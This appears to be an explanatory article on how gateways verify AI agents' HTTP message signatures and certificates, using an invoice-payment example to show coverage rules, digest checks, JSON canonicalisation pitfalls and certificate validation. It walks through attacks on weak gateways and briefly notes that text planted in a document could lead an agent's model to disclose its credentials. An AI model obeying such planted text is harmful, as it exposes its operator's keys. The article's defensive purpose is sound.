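# How a gateway verifies an AI agent's signed requests against its certificate, and what a valid signature proves

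## What a signed agent request is and what a gateway does with it

An AI agent is software that uses a trained model to act for a person or an organisation, such as by reading mail, filling in forms, or ordering and paying for goods. It does much of this work by sending HTTP requests, the same kind of message a web browser sends when someone clicks a link. A signed agent request is one of these requests with a digital signature attached. Only the holder of a secret private key can compute the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check usually happens at a gateway, the server that receives an agent's requests first and either forwards them to the service behind it or refuses them.

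Websites have long told automated visitors apart mostly by the User-Agent header (a line of text in which a client names itself) and the network address. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that anyone can copy a User-Agent line. It also notes that cloud platforms own their addresses and rent them out, so a published list of addresses does little to tie a request to the company that sent it. The reasons it gives for wanting something better include impersonation and laws that require automated systems to identify themselves.

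### An agent that pays an invoice

"Agent" here means two pieces of software together, a model and a runtime. The model is the trained network, which takes in text and produces text, including text that proposes an action. The runtime is the ordinary program around the model. It passes instructions and documents to the model, reads the output and, if the output proposes an action, builds the request. The runtime usually also gets the request signed, either with a key in its own memory or by calling a separate signing service. The model normally never handles the key. Meunier and Major use "agent" more narrowly, for the HTTP client that builds and signs the request.

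Take a company whose accounts agent pays suppliers. The model reads an invoice and writes that it should be paid, and the runtime turns that text into a request:

```
POST /payments HTTP/1.1
Host: payments.example
Content-Type: application/json

{"invoice":"INV-1184","payee":"Lindgren Paper",
 "amount":"480.00","currency":"EUR"}
```

The runtime adds three values that belong to the signature: a creation time of 1796551200, an expiry of 1796551260 and a nonce, which is a value the agent uses for only one request. The times are in seconds since the start of 1970, so the signature is created at 10:00:00 UTC on 6 December 2026 and expires 60 seconds later. The backend behind the gateway is, in this case, the payment service that will transfer the 480 euros if the gateway lets the request through.

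### Keys, hashes and certificates

A program generates the private and public keys as a pair. The owner can give the public key to anybody, because nobody can feasibly derive the private key from it. The private key, or signing key, has to stay where it is.

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length, 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. If one digit of the payment amount changes, the output changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 output. A signature over a short hash can therefore protect a long text. The payment request relies on this because the standard for signing HTTP requests has no direct way to cover a request's body. The runtime hashes the body, puts the result in a header called the content digest, and signs the header.

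A public key alone does not identify its owner. A certificate is a statement, signed by an issuer such as a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a named subject for a stated period. Other methods also link keys to names. *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures* (Salowey and Sheffer, 2026) has the sender attach a workload identity token, which is signed and ties a public key to a named piece of software. Meunier and Major have the agent's operator publish its keys at a web address, which serves as the name.

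### Signing and verifying

The standard itself is RFC 9421, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that standardises most internet protocols. In it Backman, Richer and Sporny, in *HTTP Message Signatures*, reduce the cryptography to two functions:

```
HTTP_SIGN   (M, Ks)    ->  S
HTTP_VERIFY (M, Kv, S) ->  V
```

M is the signature base, the exact string of bytes that the signer builds from chosen parts of the request. Ks is the signing key, and S is the resulting signature, which travels in a header. Kv is the verification key, here the agent's public key. V is true or false.

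The gateway builds its own M from the request it receives, following the same rules as the agent, because M is not sent with the request. It uses this copy in HTTP_VERIFY. If someone changes 480.00 to 4800.00 in transit, the body no longer matches the content digest, and a gateway that hashes the body will detect the change. If the attacker also replaces the digest with a correct one for the new body, the gateway's M differs from the M that the agent signed, and V is false.

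Either function can use any of several algorithms. The registry that Backman and colleagues set up began with six: two forms of RSA, two of ECDSA, Ed25519 and HMAC. With HMAC, the signer and verifier share one secret, so a gateway that can check an HMAC can also produce one, and so can anyone who breaks into the gateway. With the other five, an intruder would find only public keys, which can't create signatures. Backman and colleagues use the term "digital signature" only for these five, and an agent that signs payments should use one of them.

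In outline, the gateway finds the signature, obtains the agent's public key and checks the certificate that names it, confirms that the request is fresh, rebuilds M and runs HTTP_VERIFY. Failure at any step is enough to refuse the payment.

### What unforgeability promises

A result of "true" is persuasive because of a property called unforgeability, which means that nobody can feasibly make a valid signature on a new message without the private key. Cryptographers define unforgeability through a game, which *Seems Legit* (Jackson, Cremers and colleagues, 2019) sets out as follows.

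1. A challenger generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker asks for signatures on messages of their own choosing, as many as they have time for, and may pick each message after seeing the earlier answers.
3. The attacker wins by producing a message and a signature that verify together, where the message is not one of those from step 2.

A signature scheme is unforgeable if no efficient attacker has more than a negligible chance of forging a signature on a new message, even after choosing other messages for the victim to sign. A real eavesdropper has less power, because they can't choose what gets signed. If the scheme is unforgeable, someone who had recorded every payment request the accounts agent ever sent still couldn't sign one for a different payee.

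The guarantee has two limits that matter at a gateway. First, it covers only new messages. An old request with its old signature will verify again, which is why the payment carries a creation time, an expiry and a nonce. Second, the game fixes one public key at the start, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who brings a different key. Jackson and colleagues point out that with RSA-PSS, a widely used form of RSA, an attacker who has seen a signature can construct a new key pair under which the same signature verifies. An early draft of ACME, a protocol for issuing website certificates automatically, had a weakness of this kind that would have let attackers obtain certificates for any domain that used the issuer Let's Encrypt.

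To fix this, the gateway should decide which key it expects before it looks at the verification result. Backman and colleagues require this anyway, for the simpler reason that an attacker can sign a request with their own key and produce a valid signature. The whole scheme also assumes, as they state, that nobody has stolen the private key, because a thief could use it to produce valid signatures.

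### Why a bearer token is weaker

Many web services admit software on the strength of a bearer token, a string that the client sends along with each request:

```
Authorization: Bearer mF_9.B5f-4.1JqM
```

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in the same way as any other holder, without proving possession of a key. The token also isn't tied to the content of the request, so the same string could accompany a payment of 480 euros to Lindgren Paper or a payment of 48,000 euros to someone else.

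A stolen signed request is less useful to a thief than a stolen token. Someone who copies Jones and Hardt's sample token from a log file can use it to send any request it permits until it expires, 3,600 seconds after it was issued. A thief who copies the signed payment request can only resend that payment, to the same payee and for the same amount, within at most 60 seconds, and a careful gateway will already have recorded the nonce. These limits assume that the signature covers all of those parts, which is up to the signer. The thief can't sign a new request because the copied one doesn't contain the private key.

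Shared secrets also scale badly, because an agent that visits thousands of sites would have to agree on a secret with each of them. Meunier and Major reject that design as impractical beyond a few partnerships and less secure with every site added. A public key avoids this problem because a thousand sites can hold the same one.

Tokens are still useful alongside signatures because a token can express a permission, such as paying invoices up to some limit, and a signature alone expresses none. An agent can use both by sending a token and including the header that carries it among the parts of the request it signs. Backman and colleagues give this as an example of what an application might require. A gateway that requires it will reject a stolen token from anyone who lacks the agent's key.

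### Why TLS does not do the same job

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind the padlock in a browser, keeps the content of a connection secret and detects any alteration on the way. In mutual TLS, both the client and the server present certificates.

TLS protects only a single connection, and a request often crosses several. A company may run an appliance that decrypts outgoing traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again. On the receiving side, a proxy or load balancer often ends the agent's connection and opens a new one to the machine behind it. At each of these points the request is unencrypted, and a faulty or compromised proxy could change the payee before passing it on. The next TLS connection would then protect the altered version. A signature travels in the request's headers across every connection, so a verifier further along can still detect the change. Salowey and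 Sheffer wrote their protocol largely for services behind proxies that end the TLS connection.

Backman and colleagues describe an intermediate arrangement in which a proxy checks the client's TLS certificate, copies it into a header and signs that header with the proxy's own key. The signature gives the internal service good evidence that the trusted proxy saw this certificate. The service relies on the proxy for information about the agent, because it receives no signature from the agent itself.

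Salowey and Sheffer require signed requests to be sent over TLS or a channel with comparable protection. A signature does not encrypt the request, so without encryption every machine on the route could read the invoice and capture the signed request to send it again.

### The standards and their present state

RFC 9421 grew out of an older proposal, *Signing HTTP Messages*, which had reached at least its ninth revision by November 2017 (Cavage and Sporny, 2017). The IETF's HTTP working group announced its own first version in April 2020 (IETF, *I-D Action*, 2020), and the finished standard appeared in February 2024. The standard deliberately leaves each application to decide which parts of a request the signer must cover and where the verifier finds the key. Two IETF groups have been making these decisions for software that acts by itself. The Workload Identity in Multi System Environments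 (WIMSE) group deals with services that call one another. It was chartered in March 2024 (IETF, *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments*, 2024), and by November 2025 it had split its work on traffic between services into several documents, one of them on HTTP signatures. The Web Bot Auth group deals with bots and agents that visit other people's websites. Meunier (2025) presented its first drafts to the HTTP group in May 2025. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) dates the group's charter to October 2025 and its adoption of the protocol to 1 September 2026. Both protocols are still drafts in December 2026, with Web Bot Auth at version 00 from September and WIMSE at version 08 from October, so details may still change.

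Companies have started using signed requests before the texts are final. Rijo reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests and that Cloudflare, which runs proxies in front of many websites, checks signatures across its network. Visa and Mastercard have built schemes for agents' purchases on the same foundation. Google is more cautious. It signs only some of its agent's requests, calls the arrangement experimental and advises sites to keep checking network addresses by default.

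### Two questions about the payment

Whoever runs the gateway in front of the payment service wants to know whether this key signed this request just now. The signature, certificate, times and nonce all help answer that, and the answer can be very reliable if the gateway checks them properly.

A valid signature is much less useful for showing that an approved model produced the request. Meunier and Major state that it establishes neither who operates an agent nor whether the agent is benign. In the accounts agent, the runtime obtains the signature, and it can obtain one for any text. If an engineer had swapped in a different model, or a clerk had typed the payment into the runtime's queue by hand, the gateway would have received the same bytes with an equally valid signature.

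## Which parts of the request the signature covers

A signature protects only the parts of a request that the signer chose to include, which Backman and colleagues call covered components. Some are ordinary headers, such as the content type. Others are derived components, whose names begin with @. The signer and the gateway each work out the values of these from the request. In the payment request, `@method` is POST and `@authority`, the host, is payments.example.

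Anyone who handles the request on its way can change a part the signature doesn't cover, and the signature will still verify. In the standard's own worked example, the signature on a request to `/foo?param=Value&Pet=dog` covers the method, the host, the path and three headers that describe the body. It doesn't cover the query, which is the part of the address after the question mark, so someone could change `Pet=dog` to `Pet=cat` without invalidating the signature.

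### Building the signature base

To build the signature base, the runtime starts with an empty string and goes through the covered components in order. For each one it appends the name in double quotes, a colon, a space, the value and a line break. It then appends one more line, which holds the signature's own parameters. For the payment request the result could look like this, with capitals standing in for values that the runtime would fill in:

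```
"@method": POST
"@authority": payments.example
"@path": /payments
"@query": ?
"content-type": application/json
"content-digest": sha-256=:DIGEST-OF-BODY:
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path" "@query"
  "content-type" "content-digest");created=1796551200
  ;expires=1796551260;nonce="NONCE";keyid="KEY-ID"
```

The last entry is a single line in the real string and appears wrapped here only to fit.

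The `@method` line ties the signature to POST, so nobody can reuse it for a DELETE. The `@authority` line holds the host in lower case, without a default port number. HTTP/1.1 sends the host in the Host header, but newer versions use a different field, and a proxy may translate between them. Backman and colleagues therefore advise signing `@authority` instead of the Host header.

The `@query` line stops anyone from adding a query to the payment address without invalidating the signature. The address has no query, so the standard sets the line's value to a lone question mark. Without this line, someone could append `?priority=urgent` and the signature would still verify, because `@path` stops before the question mark.

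When building the base, the agent and the gateway write header names in lower case and remove spaces around each value. If a header occurs several times, they join its values with a comma and a space. They follow these rules because they must produce the same bytes even though HTTP lets proxies reorder headers, combine repeated ones and convert between versions.

Some of the rules are there to stop attacks:

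- No value may contain a line break. Otherwise an attacker could put text into a header that looks like a further line of the base.
- The gateway must work out every name that begins with @ from the request and never look it up among the headers. Some servers wrongly accept a header called `@method`. On such a server an attacker could send a POST with the extra header `@method: GET` and attach a signature taken from a real GET.
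- If a covered header is missing, or a name appears twice in the list, the gateway must stop with an error and not build a base at all.

Joining repeated headers can also produce the same line from different headers. A header sent once as `value, with, lots, of, commas` produces the same line as two headers that hold `value, with, lots` and `of, commas`, although an application might treat them differently. The standard has an option that encodes each value separately, so the two cases produce different lines.

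### Why nobody can swap the timestamp or the nonce

The runtime signs the finished string and adds two headers to the request:

```
Signature-Input: pay=("@method" "@authority" "@path" "@query"
  "content-type" "content-digest");created=1796551200
  ;expires=1796551260;nonce="NONCE";keyid="KEY-ID"
Signature: pay=:SIGNATURE:
```

The first header lists the components to use, in order, along with parameters such as the time and the nonce. The gateway takes the last line of its own signature base from this header. The header is plain text, so a thief who has copied yesterday's payment request can change the time or the nonce, but the gateway's signature base will then differ from the one the agent signed, and verification will fail. If the thief changes neither, the signature verifies, but the gateway can see from the time that the request is old.

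The last line also protects the list of components. An attacker who wants to alter the body might delete `"content-digest"` from the list so that the gateway ignores the digest. The gateway would then build a base with one line fewer and a different last line, and the signature would fail. Backman and colleagues require the last line in every signature base.

The last line includes everything in the header except the label, which is `pay` in this case. A proxy may rename the label, so a gateway shouldn't attach any meaning to it.

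Nobody can change the list of covered components after signing, but the list may have been too short from the start. The standard even allows an empty list. A signature that covers no components would fit any request, so anyone who intercepted it could attach it to a request of their own. The gateway therefore has to check the signer's list against its own minimum list. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a specification for buying from online shops through software, includes such a check. The verification routine in its *Message Signatures* determines which components must be signed for each request and rejects the signature as "coverage_insufficient" if one is missing.

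### The content digest

The signature covers the body through the content digest, which comes from a separate standard, RFC 9530. Polli and Pardue, in *Digest Fields*, define the Content-Digest header as the name of a hash function followed by the hash of the body. For the body `{"hello": "world"}`, RFC 9421 gives this value:

```
Content-Digest: sha-256=:X48E9qOokqqrvdts8nOJRJN3OWDUoyWxBf7kbu9DBPE=:
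```

An unsigned digest protects against accidental changes to the body but not deliberate ones. Polli and Pardue note that someone on the route can change the body, hash the new version and replace the digest header. A signature that covers the digest prevents this.

The gateway still has to hash the body it received and compare the result with the digest in the header, because the signature covers only the header's text. If the gateway skips the comparison, an attacker can send any body with the old digest, and every line of the signature base will still be correct. This step is easy to miss because Polli and Pardue allow a recipient to ignore digests, so an HTTP library can follow their standard without ever checking one. Backman and colleagues warn that checking the signature alone is not enough, and Salowey and Sheffer require the comparison in WIMSE, the IETF's scheme for services that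 call one another.

The signer should cover the content type as well as the digest. The content type specifies how the recipient should read the bytes, and changing it doesn't change the digest. UCP and WIMSE both require the signature to cover the content type for requests with a body.

Hashing the body has drawbacks. The digest normally sits in a header, and headers go out before the body, so the sender needs the complete body before it can send the first byte. That makes no difference to a payment request of under a hundred bytes, but it rules out streaming, in which a program sends a large body piece by piece while still producing it. HTTP allows some headers to follow the body as trailers, so a sender could hash the bytes as they go out and put the digest at the end. But proxies may drop trailers, and a recipient that starts work before the trailer arrives is acting on unchecked data.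 The gateway must also read the whole body before it can accept the request. An attacker could exploit this by sending enormous bodies, so the gateway should refuse bodies above some size before hashing them.

The digest is a hash of the body as sent, so if a proxy compresses the body, the digest no longer matches, even though the JSON is unchanged.

### Why calls to a tool server need a covered body

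For many web requests, the method and address show most of what the request does. A POST to `/payments` is a payment, even if the amount is in the body. Tool servers offer a model functions such as searching a catalogue or placing an order, and many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for such calls. With these servers, however, the client typically posts every call to one address and puts the tool's name and arguments in the body. In an example from UCP, an agent completes a purchase with a POST to `/mcp` on business.example.com, and only the body shows that the tool is `complete_checkout` and which purchase it should complete.

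A catalogue search on the same server would have the same method, host and path as the purchase, so a signature covering only those three would have identical component lines for both requests. Someone who intercepted a signed search could replace its body with a call to `complete_checkout`, and the gateway would accept the purchase as the agent's own. Covering more of the address wouldn't help, because the address is the same for every call.

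Some servers put the tool's name in the path. *ApertoID-Signature* (Ferro, 2026), a proposed signing scheme for AI agents, uses the path `/mcp/tools/search` in an example. If the signature covered this path but not the body, an attacker couldn't switch to another tool but could still change the search text and the limit of 10 results, which are in the body.

Web Bot Auth, the IETF's scheme for bots that visit other people's websites, makes signing the body optional. Meunier and Major explain that most automated traffic consists of GET requests, which normally have no body, and that requiring a digest of the body would stop agents from streaming it as they produce it. That reasoning suits a crawler that reads web pages, but tool calls are POST requests with everything important in the body. A gateway in front of a tool server should therefore require the digest, which Web Bot Auth allows agents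 to include.

### Raw bytes or normalised JSON

The content digest is a hash of the exact bytes of the body. The payment body in the example has a line break and a space before `"amount"`. If a proxy reads the JSON and writes it out again without them, the hash changes even though the payment is the same, and the gateway refuses the request.

The alternative is to hash a normalised form, so that any two ways of writing the same data produce the same hash. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, published as RFC 8785, define such a form. It's an informational document and not an IETF standard. A program that follows it does this:

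1. It parses the JSON and rejects input that breaks certain rules, such as the rule against repeated property names.
2. It removes all spaces and line breaks between the elements.
3. It writes every number and string in one fixed way, the way JavaScript does.
4. It sorts the properties of every object by name but leaves the order of lists alone.
5. It encodes the result as UTF-8.

The payment body becomes:

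```
{"amount":"480.00","currency":"EUR","invoice":"INV-1184","payee":"Lindgren Paper"}
```

The agent and the gateway would each compute this text and hash it, while the request could keep its original layout. The signature would then remain valid even if a proxy reformatted the JSON or a database didn't preserve its spacing or property order.

The price is that the gateway no longer checks the bytes that arrived. It checks what its parser made of them, and parsers can differ. Duplicate keys are the clearest danger. Suppose an attacker adds a second amount to the end of the signed payment:

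```
{"invoice":"INV-1184","payee":"Lindgren Paper",
 "amount":"480.00","currency":"EUR","amount":"4800.00"}
```

When a name appears twice in a JSON object, some parsers keep the first value and others keep the last. If the gateway's parser keeps the first, the normalised text is exactly what the agent signed, and the check passes. If the payment service then receives the raw bytes and its parser keeps the last, it pays 4,800 euros. Rundgren and colleagues forbid duplicate names in their scheme's input, so a correct implementation would reject this body. But if a programmer puts an ordinary JSON parser in front of the normaliser, the duplicate may never reach it, because the parser has already discarded one of the values. The attack fails if the hash covers the raw bytes, because the bytes the attacker added change the hash.

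Numbers cause a similar problem. The scheme treats every number as a double-precision value, the usual 64-bit format for numbers with a fractional part. So 4.50 becomes 4.5, which is harmless, but 333333333.33333329 becomes 333333333.3333333. Whole numbers are safe only up to 9007199254740991. For example, a program that parses 9007199254740993 as a double gets 9007199254740992. If these were account numbers, both would normalise to the same text, and a signature for one would also be valid for the other. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such values as strings, which their scheme doesn't round. The payment example writes its amount as a string.

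Unicode can represent a letter such as é either as one character or as an e followed by an accent. The scheme doesn't convert between the two, so if a proxy does, it will break the signature on a payment to a supplier with an accented name.

The main hazard with raw bytes is that a proxy may rewrite the body and cause valid requests to fail. UCP therefore forbids proxies and gateways from re-serializing JSON. That rule works only if the company controls every machine on the route, or at least knows what each one does. Frequent false alarms are also a security problem, because operators may switch the check off. Backman and colleagues suggest that the signer and the verifier compare their signature bases to find the line that changed. If the change is harmless, they can agree to cover something else, but they should keep the component covered if they suspect an attacker.

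Hashing the raw bytes of the body works better for a request that a gateway checks on arrival. The gateway can hash the body before parsing the JSON, and implementations in different programming languages will compute the same hash. Normalising the JSON first is more useful for a record that someone will verify much later, after several systems have stored it and written it out again. UCP uses raw bytes for requests and normalised JSON for lasting records.

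### What each profile requires

A profile is the set of rules an application adds to RFC 9421, including which components a signer must cover. Web Bot Auth, WIMSE and UCP are profiles, while ApertoID has its own, simpler format.

| Scheme | Method and address | Body | How the signature names the recipient | Main reason for the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth (Meunier and Major) | Host or full address required; method and path recommended for a narrower signature | Optional | Host, alone or within the full address | Most bot traffic has no body, and a required digest would prevent streaming |
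| WIMSE (Salowey and Sheffer) | Method, path and query | Digest required if there is a body | A separate signed parameter; the host is left out | Proxies and load balancers often rewrite the host |
| ApertoID (Ferro) | Method, path and query | Hash always required, even for an empty body | Not at all; the scheme relies on TLS | A short program can implement it |
| UCP | Method, host and path, and the query if there is one | Digest required if there is a body | Host | A purchase must not be movable to another shop, address or order |

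Web Bot Auth requires the agent's signature to cover only the host or full address and a header that says where to find the agent's keys. Meunier and Major warn that, until it expires, a signature over the host alone is valid for any method, path and body sent to that host. They recommend covering more of the request but don't require it.

Caching affects the choice between signing the host and signing the full address. A cache may put query parameters into a standard order so that `?a=1&b=2` and `?b=2&a=1` share one stored page. Reordering them would break a signature over the full address. An agent can avoid this problem by covering individual query parameters instead, because their order in the address then doesn't matter.

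Narrow coverage also saves some data when it lets an agent reuse a signature for many requests. Newer versions of HTTP can replace a repeated header with a short reference, so the signature takes up almost no space after the first request. But anyone who sees the signature can use it much like a bearer token, and Meunier and Major list signature reuse across requests among the practices to avoid.

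Salowey and Sheffer's WIMSE signature covers nearly everything about the request except the host. Load balancers commonly replace the public host name with an internal machine's name, and a signature over the host would then fail at the service behind them. Instead, the sender writes the intended recipient into a parameter called `wimse-aud`. For the payment, this would by default be `https://payments.example/payments`. The parameter is part of the last line of the signature base, so changing it would invalidate the signature, and proxies have no reason to change it.

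The recipient compares the value character by character with a list in its own configuration, so even a trailing slash counts as a difference. The recipient must not take the expected value from the request's Host header, because an attacker who redirected the request could set that header to match.

RFC 9421 describes another solution to this problem, in which an operator configures the internal service with the public host name to use when rebuilding the signature base. It warns that a misconfigured service could accept requests meant for a different one. A gateway that receives the agent's requests first may not have this problem, because the host often changes only after the gateway checks the signature.

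**ApertoID.** Ferro wants a scheme that a programmer can add to any server in under 100 lines of code. There is no list of components to read, because the string always has the same seven lines. For the payment they would be:

```
buyer.example
accounts
1796551200
NONCE
POST
/payments
HASH-OF-BODY
```

The first two lines name the agent's domain and the agent. Since the format is fixed, a signer can't leave out the body, and an attacker has no list of covered parts to tamper with. However, the signed text doesn't name the receiving service, payments.example. If two payment services both accept this agent's key, the signature is valid at either of them, and a dishonest employee at one could forward the request to the other. Ferro acknowledges this and leaves a fix to a later version. The signature also covers no other headers, so an agent that sends an access token with its request can't tie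 the token to the signature, which RFC 9421 allows.

**UCP** has the strictest requirements of the four for the destination and the body together. It also requires the signature to cover the Idempotency-Key header when the request has one. This header carries an order's unique identifier, which lets the shop recognise a repeated order. An agent can make one signature that satisfies both UCP and Web Bot Auth, because Web Bot Auth accepts extra components. A minimal Web Bot Auth signature fails UCP's check because it lacks some required components.

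UCP's list of method, host, path, query, content type and digest is a sensible minimum for the accounts agent to sign. If a load balancer changes the host before the gateway checks the signature, the WIMSE parameter can replace the host in that list.

### Changing 480 euros to 4,800

Suppose a compromised proxy sits between the agent and the gateway. It decrypts the traffic, so TLS doesn't stop it from editing the payment. It changes the amount from 480.00 to 4800.00 and can change any header, but it doesn't have the agent's signing key. Whether the gateway rejects the altered request depends on what the signature covers and what the gateway checks.

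| Coverage and checks | Proxy changes only the body | Proxy changes the body and updates the digest |
|---|---|---|
| Only the host is covered | Accepted | Accepted |
| Digest covered, but the gateway doesn't recompute it | Accepted | Rejected, because the signature fails |
| Digest covered, and the gateway recomputes it | Rejected, because the hash doesn't match | Rejected, because the signature fails |

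If the signature covers only the host, the signature base contains nothing about the body. Both versions of the attack then succeed, and the gateway forwards a payment of 4,800 euros with a valid signature. Recomputing the digest would help little, because the proxy can replace an uncovered digest with a correct one for the new body.

In the middle case, the proxy only has to leave the old digest in place. The gateway copies that digest into the signature base, the result matches what the agent signed, and the payment goes through. If the signature also covered the body's length, as in the RFC 9421 example, the gateway would catch a change from 480.00 to 4800.00, which adds one character. But the proxy could instead write 4800.0, which is the same length as the original and which most software would read as 4,800.

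Only the third arrangement rejects the altered payment whatever the proxy does with the digest.

Testers can also miss the problem in the middle row. A tester might change the amount with a tool that automatically updates the Content-Digest header. The gateway would reject the request because the header changed, but the tester could conclude that the gateway protects the body. To discover that the check is missing, the tester has to change the body and leave the header as it was.

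## How a certificate ties the signing key to an agent

The gateway can catch an altered payment only if it checks the signature with the accounts agent's public key. An attacker can sign the altered payment with their own private key, and that signature will verify under the attacker's public key. So the gateway needs evidence, from someone other than the sender, that a particular public key belongs to the accounts agent. This evidence is usually a certificate.

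### What a certificate contains

A certificate for the accounts agent could hold the following fields, written here as readable text:

```
Subject:        wimse://buyer.example/accounts
Public key:     Ed25519, PUBLIC-KEY
Issuer:         Buyer Workload Issuer
Serial number:  7301
Valid from:     2026-12-06 09:30:00 UTC
Valid until:    2026-12-06 10:30:00 UTC
Permitted use:  making signatures, not issuing certificates
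Signature:      ISSUER-SIGNATURE
```

The subject is the agent's name. Its first part, `buyer.example`, is the trust domain, the set of names that one organisation controls. The gateway will use the public key in HTTP_VERIFY. The issuer is whoever made the statement, and the serial number lets the issuer refer to this certificate later, for example to withdraw it. The dates limit how long the statement holds, and the permitted use limits what the key may be used for.

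The last field is the issuer's signature over all the other fields. The payment therefore involves two keys. The issuer signed the certificate with its own key at 09:30, and the agent signed the request with its own key at 10:00. Some certificates also include a measured configuration of the software that uses the agent's key, but the fields above don't describe the model.

### What happens if the gateway skips a check

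The gateway needs a list of trusted issuers and their public keys, set up in advance, so that it can reject certificates from anyone else. Without this check, an attacker could generate a key pair, write a certificate that gives the subject as `wimse://buyer.example/accounts` with the attacker's public key, and sign it with a second key they had just made. The issuer's signature would be valid, the dates would be current, and the payment request would verify.

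The gateway also mustn't let the sender add to that list. *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026) points out that a token can contain its issuer's web address. If a gateway downloaded the issuer's key from that address, anyone could set up a website, call it an issuer and gain access. The paper requires operators to distribute the trusted issuers and keys through a separate secure channel.

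The issuer's name alone doesn't protect the gateway, because anyone can put it in a certificate. If the gateway checks the name against its list but doesn't verify the issuer's signature, an attacker can copy the agent's real certificate and replace only the public key with their own.

A gateway that serves several companies will trust several issuers, and it must also check that each one is entitled to name the subject in question. Say the payment service trusts one issuer for buyer.example and another for the supplier, Lindgren Paper. If either could name any subject, a dishonest administrator at Lindgren Paper could issue a certificate for buyer.example's accounts agent and use it to pay Lindgren Paper. Campbell and colleagues prevent this by having the gateway tie each trust domain to its own issuers. <br>

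An attacker might instead copy the accounts agent's real certificate and attach it to a forged payment. Copies are easy to get because certificates aren't secret, and an agent may send its own with every request. The copy passes every check on the certificate itself, but the attack fails because the attacker doesn't have the private key, and a signature made with any other key doesn't verify under the public key in the certificate.

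That protection depends on the gateway verifying the signature with the key in the certificate. Sigilum, a service that checks signed requests from agents, has the agent send its public key in one header and its certificate in another. According to its documentation, the service confirms that the public key matches the one in the certificate. Without this check, an attacker could send an agent's real certificate to claim its name, and their own public key to verify the signature.

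The remaining checks stop people who once had a legitimate key, or who have a legitimate key for something else:

- **Dates.** If the gateway ignores them, someone who finds an old private key on a discarded disk can use it years after the certificate expired.
- **Revocation.** An issuer revokes a certificate by withdrawing it before it expires, usually because someone has stolen the key. A gateway that doesn't ask about revocation will accept the thief's requests until the expiry date.
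- **Permitted use.** Issuers often work in a chain, in which a main issuer certifies a lesser one that certifies the agents. If the gateway follows the chain without checking permitted use, the accounts agent's key could act as one more issuer and certify new agents.

### X.509 certificates, SPIFFE and workload identity tokens

An X.509 certificate, the kind TLS uses, can carry several names, but Campbell and colleagues allow only one that identifies the workload, their word for a running piece of software. This name is a URI, like the subject in the example. If a certificate named both an agent that may read invoices and one that may pay them, the gateway couldn't determine which permissions to apply or which name to log.

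Many companies already name their software this way through SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, using identifiers such as `spiffe://buyer.example/accounts`. Two of SPIFFE's three credential formats suit signed requests. These are the X.509 certificate and a version of the workload identity token. The third, the JWT-SVID, does not, because it is a bearer token and gives the gateway no key for checking a signature.

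The workload identity token does the same job as a certificate in a format that is easier to send in a header. For the accounts agent, the decoded token could be:

```
{"alg":"ES256", "kid":"June 5", "typ":"wit+jwt"}

{"sub":"wimse://buyer.example/accounts",
 "iat":1796549400,
 "exp":1796553000,
 "cnf":{"jwk":{"kty":"OKP", "crv":"Ed25519",
               "alg":"EdDSA", "x":"PUBLIC-KEY"}}}
```

The first line gives the algorithm for the issuer's signature, ES256, and the label of the issuer's key. The signature itself isn't shown. In the second part, `sub` is the subject, `iat` and `exp` are the times of issue and expiry, and `cnf` holds the agent's public key. The issuer and the agent can use different algorithms, as they do here. The issuer's name is optional because the gateway finds the issuer from the trust domain in `sub`.

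Campbell and colleagues forbid its use as a bearer token, so the agent must sign each request as well.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies these formats to AI agents. It treats an agent as a workload like any other and proposes no new credential. Each agent gets exactly one identifier, which may be a SPIFFE identifier, and every credential must have an expiry time. The paper also forbids giving the language model access to the credentials, because text planted in a document could cause the model to disclose them.

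The latest version of Kasselman and colleagues' draft under its original name, draft-klrc-aiagent-auth, is 03, from 6 July 2026. The WIMSE group has since adopted the work, and draft-ietf-wimse-aims has replaced the original draft. AIMS stands for Agent Identity Management System, Kasselman and colleagues' term for everything needed to issue, check and withdraw an agent's identity.

*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts AIMS to platforms that run many agents for each customer. Every agent has an opaque identifier that the platform never reassigns. Otherwise, if a service stored permissions under a retired agent's identifier, a new agent given that identifier could inherit the old one's right to make payments.

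### Credentials designed for agents

Other researchers think that the existing formats leave out too much. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, argue that X.509 and SPIFFE tie a key to one thing, such as a domain or a running program, while a recipient may want to know who wrote the agent, what code it runs, who operates it and where. They propose an Agent Identity Card that covers all four:

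```
AIC = Sign_GAR(DID_agent || K_pub || S_max)
```

GAR is a Global Agent Registry, which issues the certificate. DID_agent is an identifier derived from the developer, the code package and the deployment. K_pub is the agent's public key, and S_max is the largest set of permissions the agent may ever have. The `||` sign means the parts are joined. The registry also checks the operator's login with a service such as Google or GitHub.

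The card gives a gateway more information for its decision, but in this formula only the registry signs. The gateway therefore relies on the registry to have checked the developer, code and operator properly. The registry compares the code's hash when it issues the card, so this check doesn't show what the machine is running an hour later. Zou and colleagues present the design in a position paper and leave proofs and performance tests to later work.

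*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) spreads trust across more parties. An outside certificate authority certifies the agent's identifier and public key. The user then signs the agent's keys and network address, and a central registry called the Provider signs the whole record. Other agents check both signatures, so the Provider can't secretly replace an agent's keys by itself. Users can deactivate only their own agents. SAGA uses these credentials to set up TLS connections and access tokens between agents, but it doesn't sign each HTTP request.

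**Sigilum** uses a short JSON certificate containing a namespace, a key, an issue date and the issuer's signature. The company's "gateway" issues the certificate and signs requests on the agent's side, unlike the receiving gateway in the payment example. The expiry date is optional and is null in the documentation's sample certificate. The documentation lists nine checks on each request, none of them for revocation. If these are the only checks, a stolen key whose certificate has no expiry date works indefinitely.

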